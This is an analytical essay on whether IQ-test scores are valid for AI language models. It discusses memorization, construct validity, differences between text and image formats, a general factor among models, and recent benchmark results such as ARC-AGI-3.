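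A cleaner experiment would change the questions but not the difficulty. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has some of the material for one, with 140 picture puzzles from a published set called RAVEN and 200 newly generated puzzles made of characters and strings. Because the old puzzles are pictures and the new ones are text, a difference between a model's two scores could come from the format rather than from memorization.

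The study did, however, give the new text puzzles to people. Nine people who chose from eight options averaged 43%, and nine who wrote their own answers averaged 44%. Eighteen people are far too few for a norm group, but they worked on the same kind of text puzzle as the models, whereas the people whose scores set Mensa Norway's scale worked on picture puzzles.

A more direct test for memorization is whether a model recognizes a question's original wording. *CresOWLve* (2026), a Russian and English benchmark of puzzles that require creative thinking and real-world knowledge, applied this test to the 580 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. GPT-4o wrote three slightly reworded versions of each question. Gemini then had to pick out the original in multiple-choice quizzes, with its reasoning effort set low so that it would rely more on memory. It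 was right 73% of the time on average, against 25% for guessing.

This is fairly strong evidence that Gemini had seen many of those questions in training, although an original question can also stand out because it reads more naturally than a machine's rewording. The 580 questions were the most likely to have been memorized, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. They are also not matrix puzzles, but the same quiz would work on any question written in words. Researchers could run it on Lott's published descriptions of the Mensa Norway puzzles, and the result would not depend on how hard the offline test is.

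## Construct validity: does the score mean the same thing for a model?

Suppose a model gets 30 of 35 matrix puzzles right, for an IQ score of about 136, without having seen the questions or anything like them. Contamination then doesn't explain the score. In a person, such a score suggests wide ability, but new questions, even if kept secret, cannot show whether the same is true of a model.

### A test built on people's answers

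Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor reads zero, nobody will conclude that the robot is dead. Their argument follows the steps psychologists use to build a test.

The builders start from a theory about how people differ, and write questions that should depend on the trait they have in mind. They give the questions to a sample of the people the test is for, and use the answers to estimate how strongly each question really depends on the trait. They drop the questions that barely do and try again. In the simplest version, the score on question i is

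X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, α_i is the score to expect when ξ is zero, λ_i (the loading) is how much the trait affects the answer, and ε_i is everything else. Only after this work does a score support predictions, and only about the kind of people in the sample.

A model can answer the questions on an IQ test, and the usual scoring rules will convert its answers into a number. But the evidence linking that number to a trait comes from studies of people. Until someone repeats those studies with models, a model's score has no established meaning. Even repeating them may not be enough, because the theory behind the tests also came from observing people, and models may differ from one another in ways that people don't.

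Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a personality test. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether people are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

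This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. The 470 people differ from one another, but the 100 sets of answers all came from one model and vary mostly because it picks its words partly at random. If one person took the test 100 times, the differences between attempts wouldn't reveal much about personality either. Sühr and colleagues concede that it is disputable to treat a single model as a population. Personality items also have no right answers, whereas a model that completes a hard matrix has at least solved that puzzle. For IQ tests, the objection has to rest on the missing validation.

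The psychologist Russell Warne, chief scientist of the IQ-testing company Riot IQ, argues in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an IQ score is a person's standing within a human population. He says an AI system has no place on that scale because it shares none of the population's development or biology.

Anyone can work out such a rank, since the calculation needs only a number of right answers. A school could give its reasoning test for ten-year-olds to a teacher and report that the teacher beat 99.9% of ten-year-olds. The percentage would be correct but useless for predicting how the teacher will do at anything, because the school's evidence about what the scores predict comes only from children.

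Three other critics, quoted in Kowatek's article, object to the comparison more broadly. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and AI at Oxford, pointed out that cars are faster than people and submarines are better at diving, yet neither surpasses human intelligence. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, thought that a high score reveals more about the flaws of IQ tests than about the model, because the tests are easy to game with nearly unlimited memory and patience. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, noted that computers have always done some things beyond human ability, and called direct comparison with people a recent and contested practice. Wachter's analogy is a little too dismissive, because solving puzzles, unlike moving fast or diving, is at least a sample of what people mean by intelligence. But it is hard to infer the rest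 of a model's abilities from that sample.

### The separate claim that AI does not reason

Warne also writes that AI "does not infer or generalize beyond what it has learned" and that its success on IQ-type tasks comes from pattern recognition rather than thought. Someone can accept his point about the human scale without accepting this claim about how models work.

Mathematical results from 2026 count heavily against the idea that models only retrieve known answers, because a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if a network stays in one piece no matter which single link is cut, it has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Faisal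 (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, lists two more results: OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

Warne wrote in November 2025, before these results. He could still rely on his definition of intelligence, which presupposes consciousness. Under that definition, no proof or other performance by a model would count as evidence of intelligence, so his claim would no longer be about what models can do.

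None of this makes the IQ scores valid. A system can reason well enough to settle a famous conjecture and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. If it does, its score on one kind of puzzle is a poor guide to its other abilities.

### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

One way to look for such a profile is to give a model many kinds of question. Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, and four colleagues gave 18 models a set of IQ tests first published in 1996, with 14 parts covering verbal, numerical and visual questions (described in Petrova, 2026, *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*).

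The leading models scored about 125 on text and about 103 on images. Every model scored zero on a visual task that involved counting shapes hidden in a larger overlapping figure. No model got more than 20% on finding the missing number in a sequence, which is unusual alongside a verbal score in the top 5%.

The study appeared in 2026, but its models included GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, both released in 2023. Its results are therefore dated. An older model's failure to find a missing number is weak evidence about current systems, which can prove theorems.

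Its finding about Bing Chat's three modes has held up better. The creative, precise and balanced modes differed only in hidden instructions to the same underlying model, but the creative mode reached an estimated IQ of 132 and the balanced mode did worst. Psychologists assume that a test measures something fairly stable about the person who takes it. Here it is unclear whether the test-taker is the model or the model plus its instructions. Sühr and colleagues list a version of this question as an open problem, since nobody has settled whether to treat a model as an individual, a population or something else.

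The Mensa Norway test allows a cleaner comparison between formats because TrackingAI has used the same 35 puzzles in both, for example with o1 Pro.

| Models | Test | Score in words | Score with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models in Abdelkarim's study | 1996 test set, different questions in each format | about 125 | about 103 |
| o1 Pro, April 2025 | Mensa Norway, same puzzles | 122 | 86 |
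| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | TrackingAI's offline test | 136 | 136 |

On the bell curve, o1 Pro's IQ score was above those of about 93% or 18% of people, depending on how it received the questions. At roughly three IQ points per puzzle, the difference is about 12 puzzles out of 35.

People take the version with images, so 86 is more legitimately a score on Mensa's test. In a hard puzzle, the solver may have to notice that a figure is a cross laid over a diamond before they can find the rule, and a solver given a description in words can skip that step. The verbal version is still a respectable test of reasoning, and a sensible one for a model that can't see well, but it is a different test, and no norm group has taken it.

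GPT-5.6 scored the same across formats, which suggests that format no longer affects the best models' scores. The claim that chatbots can only solve IQ puzzles posed in words is out of date.

Another mismatch is in processing speed. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), an early attempt to give models the fourth edition of the WAIS, could not produce a full-scale IQ for any of them because that score requires a measure of processing speed, which the models did not have. Researchers could time a model, but the result would depend largely on its hardware, so the same model would score higher on faster chips.

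### A general factor among models

The best defense of AI IQ scores relies on correlations between tests. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do, then a puzzle score may indicate broad ability in models too.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, checked this with results downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of the initial 3,862 models were near-copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591, partly by leaving out models with similar names. They then compared scores on 12 tests covering mathematics, reading, common sense and subjects such as law and health.

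Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, more consistently than people do. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models, compared with the usual 40% to 50% for people.

Ilić and Gignac offer two mundane reasons for the high average correlation. Models don't get tired, so their tests can be very long, and long tests have less random error to weaken the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also fairly alike. None of them used pictures or included matrix questions, which are the kind of puzzle behind the headline IQ scores.

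The choice of models also affects how strongly the tests correlate. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the thousands of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard derive from very few originals. Two models with different names can share nearly all their training. If a sample contains many descendants of one strong model and many of one weak model, all the tests will correlate, because each mainly separates the two families. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but those contained even more related models.

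They were also unsure what their factor was. Their paper's title asks whether it indicates intelligence or achievement, which means doing well on material one has had the chance to learn. Having read about international law or medical genetics helps a model answer questions on those subjects. A model that has read more will do better on nearly all subjects like these, so the scores will correlate whether or not it reasons better about unfamiliar problems. In keeping with this, models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54).

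Ilić and Gignac had also predicted four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, following a standard theory of human intelligence. That structure did not fit the data, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading. The study therefore found a general factor but not the set of narrower abilities that the theory describes in people. This doesn't prove that models' abilities are organized differently from people's, since the tests were not a good match for the theory.

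Even if the factor is real and deserves to be called intelligence, it doesn't place any model on the human scale. A correlation depends only on how scores vary together within a group. Adding 30 points to every model's result on one of the 12 tests would leave all the correlations unchanged, so they can't show how far the models are above or below people. The factor can show that one model is well above the average model of March 2024, but an IQ of 100 is defined by the average person.

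Ilić and Gignac themselves cite studies that found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer, but nobody takes these findings as a reason to give those animals IQ scores on the human scale.

Connecting the two scales requires showing measurement invariance, which means that α and λ in the formula above are the same for people and models on every question. The scores of o1 Pro suggest that this can fail badly. If worded puzzles are easier for a model than for a person of equal ability, and picture puzzles are harder, then α differs between people and models, and the model's IQ score depends on which kind of puzzle the tester chose.

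According to Sühr and colleagues, a 2026 study by Jung and others compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with the same models' behavior on practical tasks. The study found that the two rankings of the models did not agree well enough for the tests to be valid for models. An IQ test would need the same kind of check, and it would probably do better, because a model that is good at puzzles is usually good at many other tasks.

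But Sühr and colleagues explain why even that would not settle the matter. If the only evidence that a new benchmark measures general intelligence is that models strong on other benchmarks are also strong on this one, all the benchmarks may be measuring how much computation went into training. They also note that MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over questions, law counts nearly six times as much, so a developer could raise a model's measured intelligence by training it on legal texts. Shea's IQ scores avoid this problem by averaging four areas equally, though someone still had to choose those areas.

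Benchmarks can still be useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order did not. TrackingAI's public and offline tests showed the same pattern in April 2025. Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can rank models, but add that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People learned from different data, so a model that outscores them on one test may well score below them on another.

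### Uneven ability in late 2026

In May 2026, a critic of high AI IQ scores cited one such test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's results table lists a July score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which reached an IQ of 136 on the offline test that same month. This gives the critic's objection some support, since a person with that IQ would presumably have found the games easier.

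The example no longer held by November 17, when the same table listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Both figures depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to the game. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
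|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI made a similar complaint in July about GPT-5.6's low score. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Memory settings therefore explain some of the gap between its IQ of 136 and its score of 7.78%.

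GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so the test is no longer an example of something easy for people but hard for the best models. Google DeepMind has since looked for other examples.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 elementary questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The strictest measure requires a model to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variations.

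None of the 18 models did this for every family. GPT-6.2 Astra came closest with 92.4%, a week after its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The top five models averaged 85.8%, although they got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt.

Much of that drop would occur even if the model's mistakes fell at random. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). People make mistakes too, and Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, a much lower standard than being right every time. They also chose the original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them, so a random sample of easy questions would make the models look better.

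Still, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. GPT-5.6 scored equally on words and images, but on puzzles made of a few clean shapes. That parity doesn't hold for cluttered pictures, such as one full of coffee mugs.
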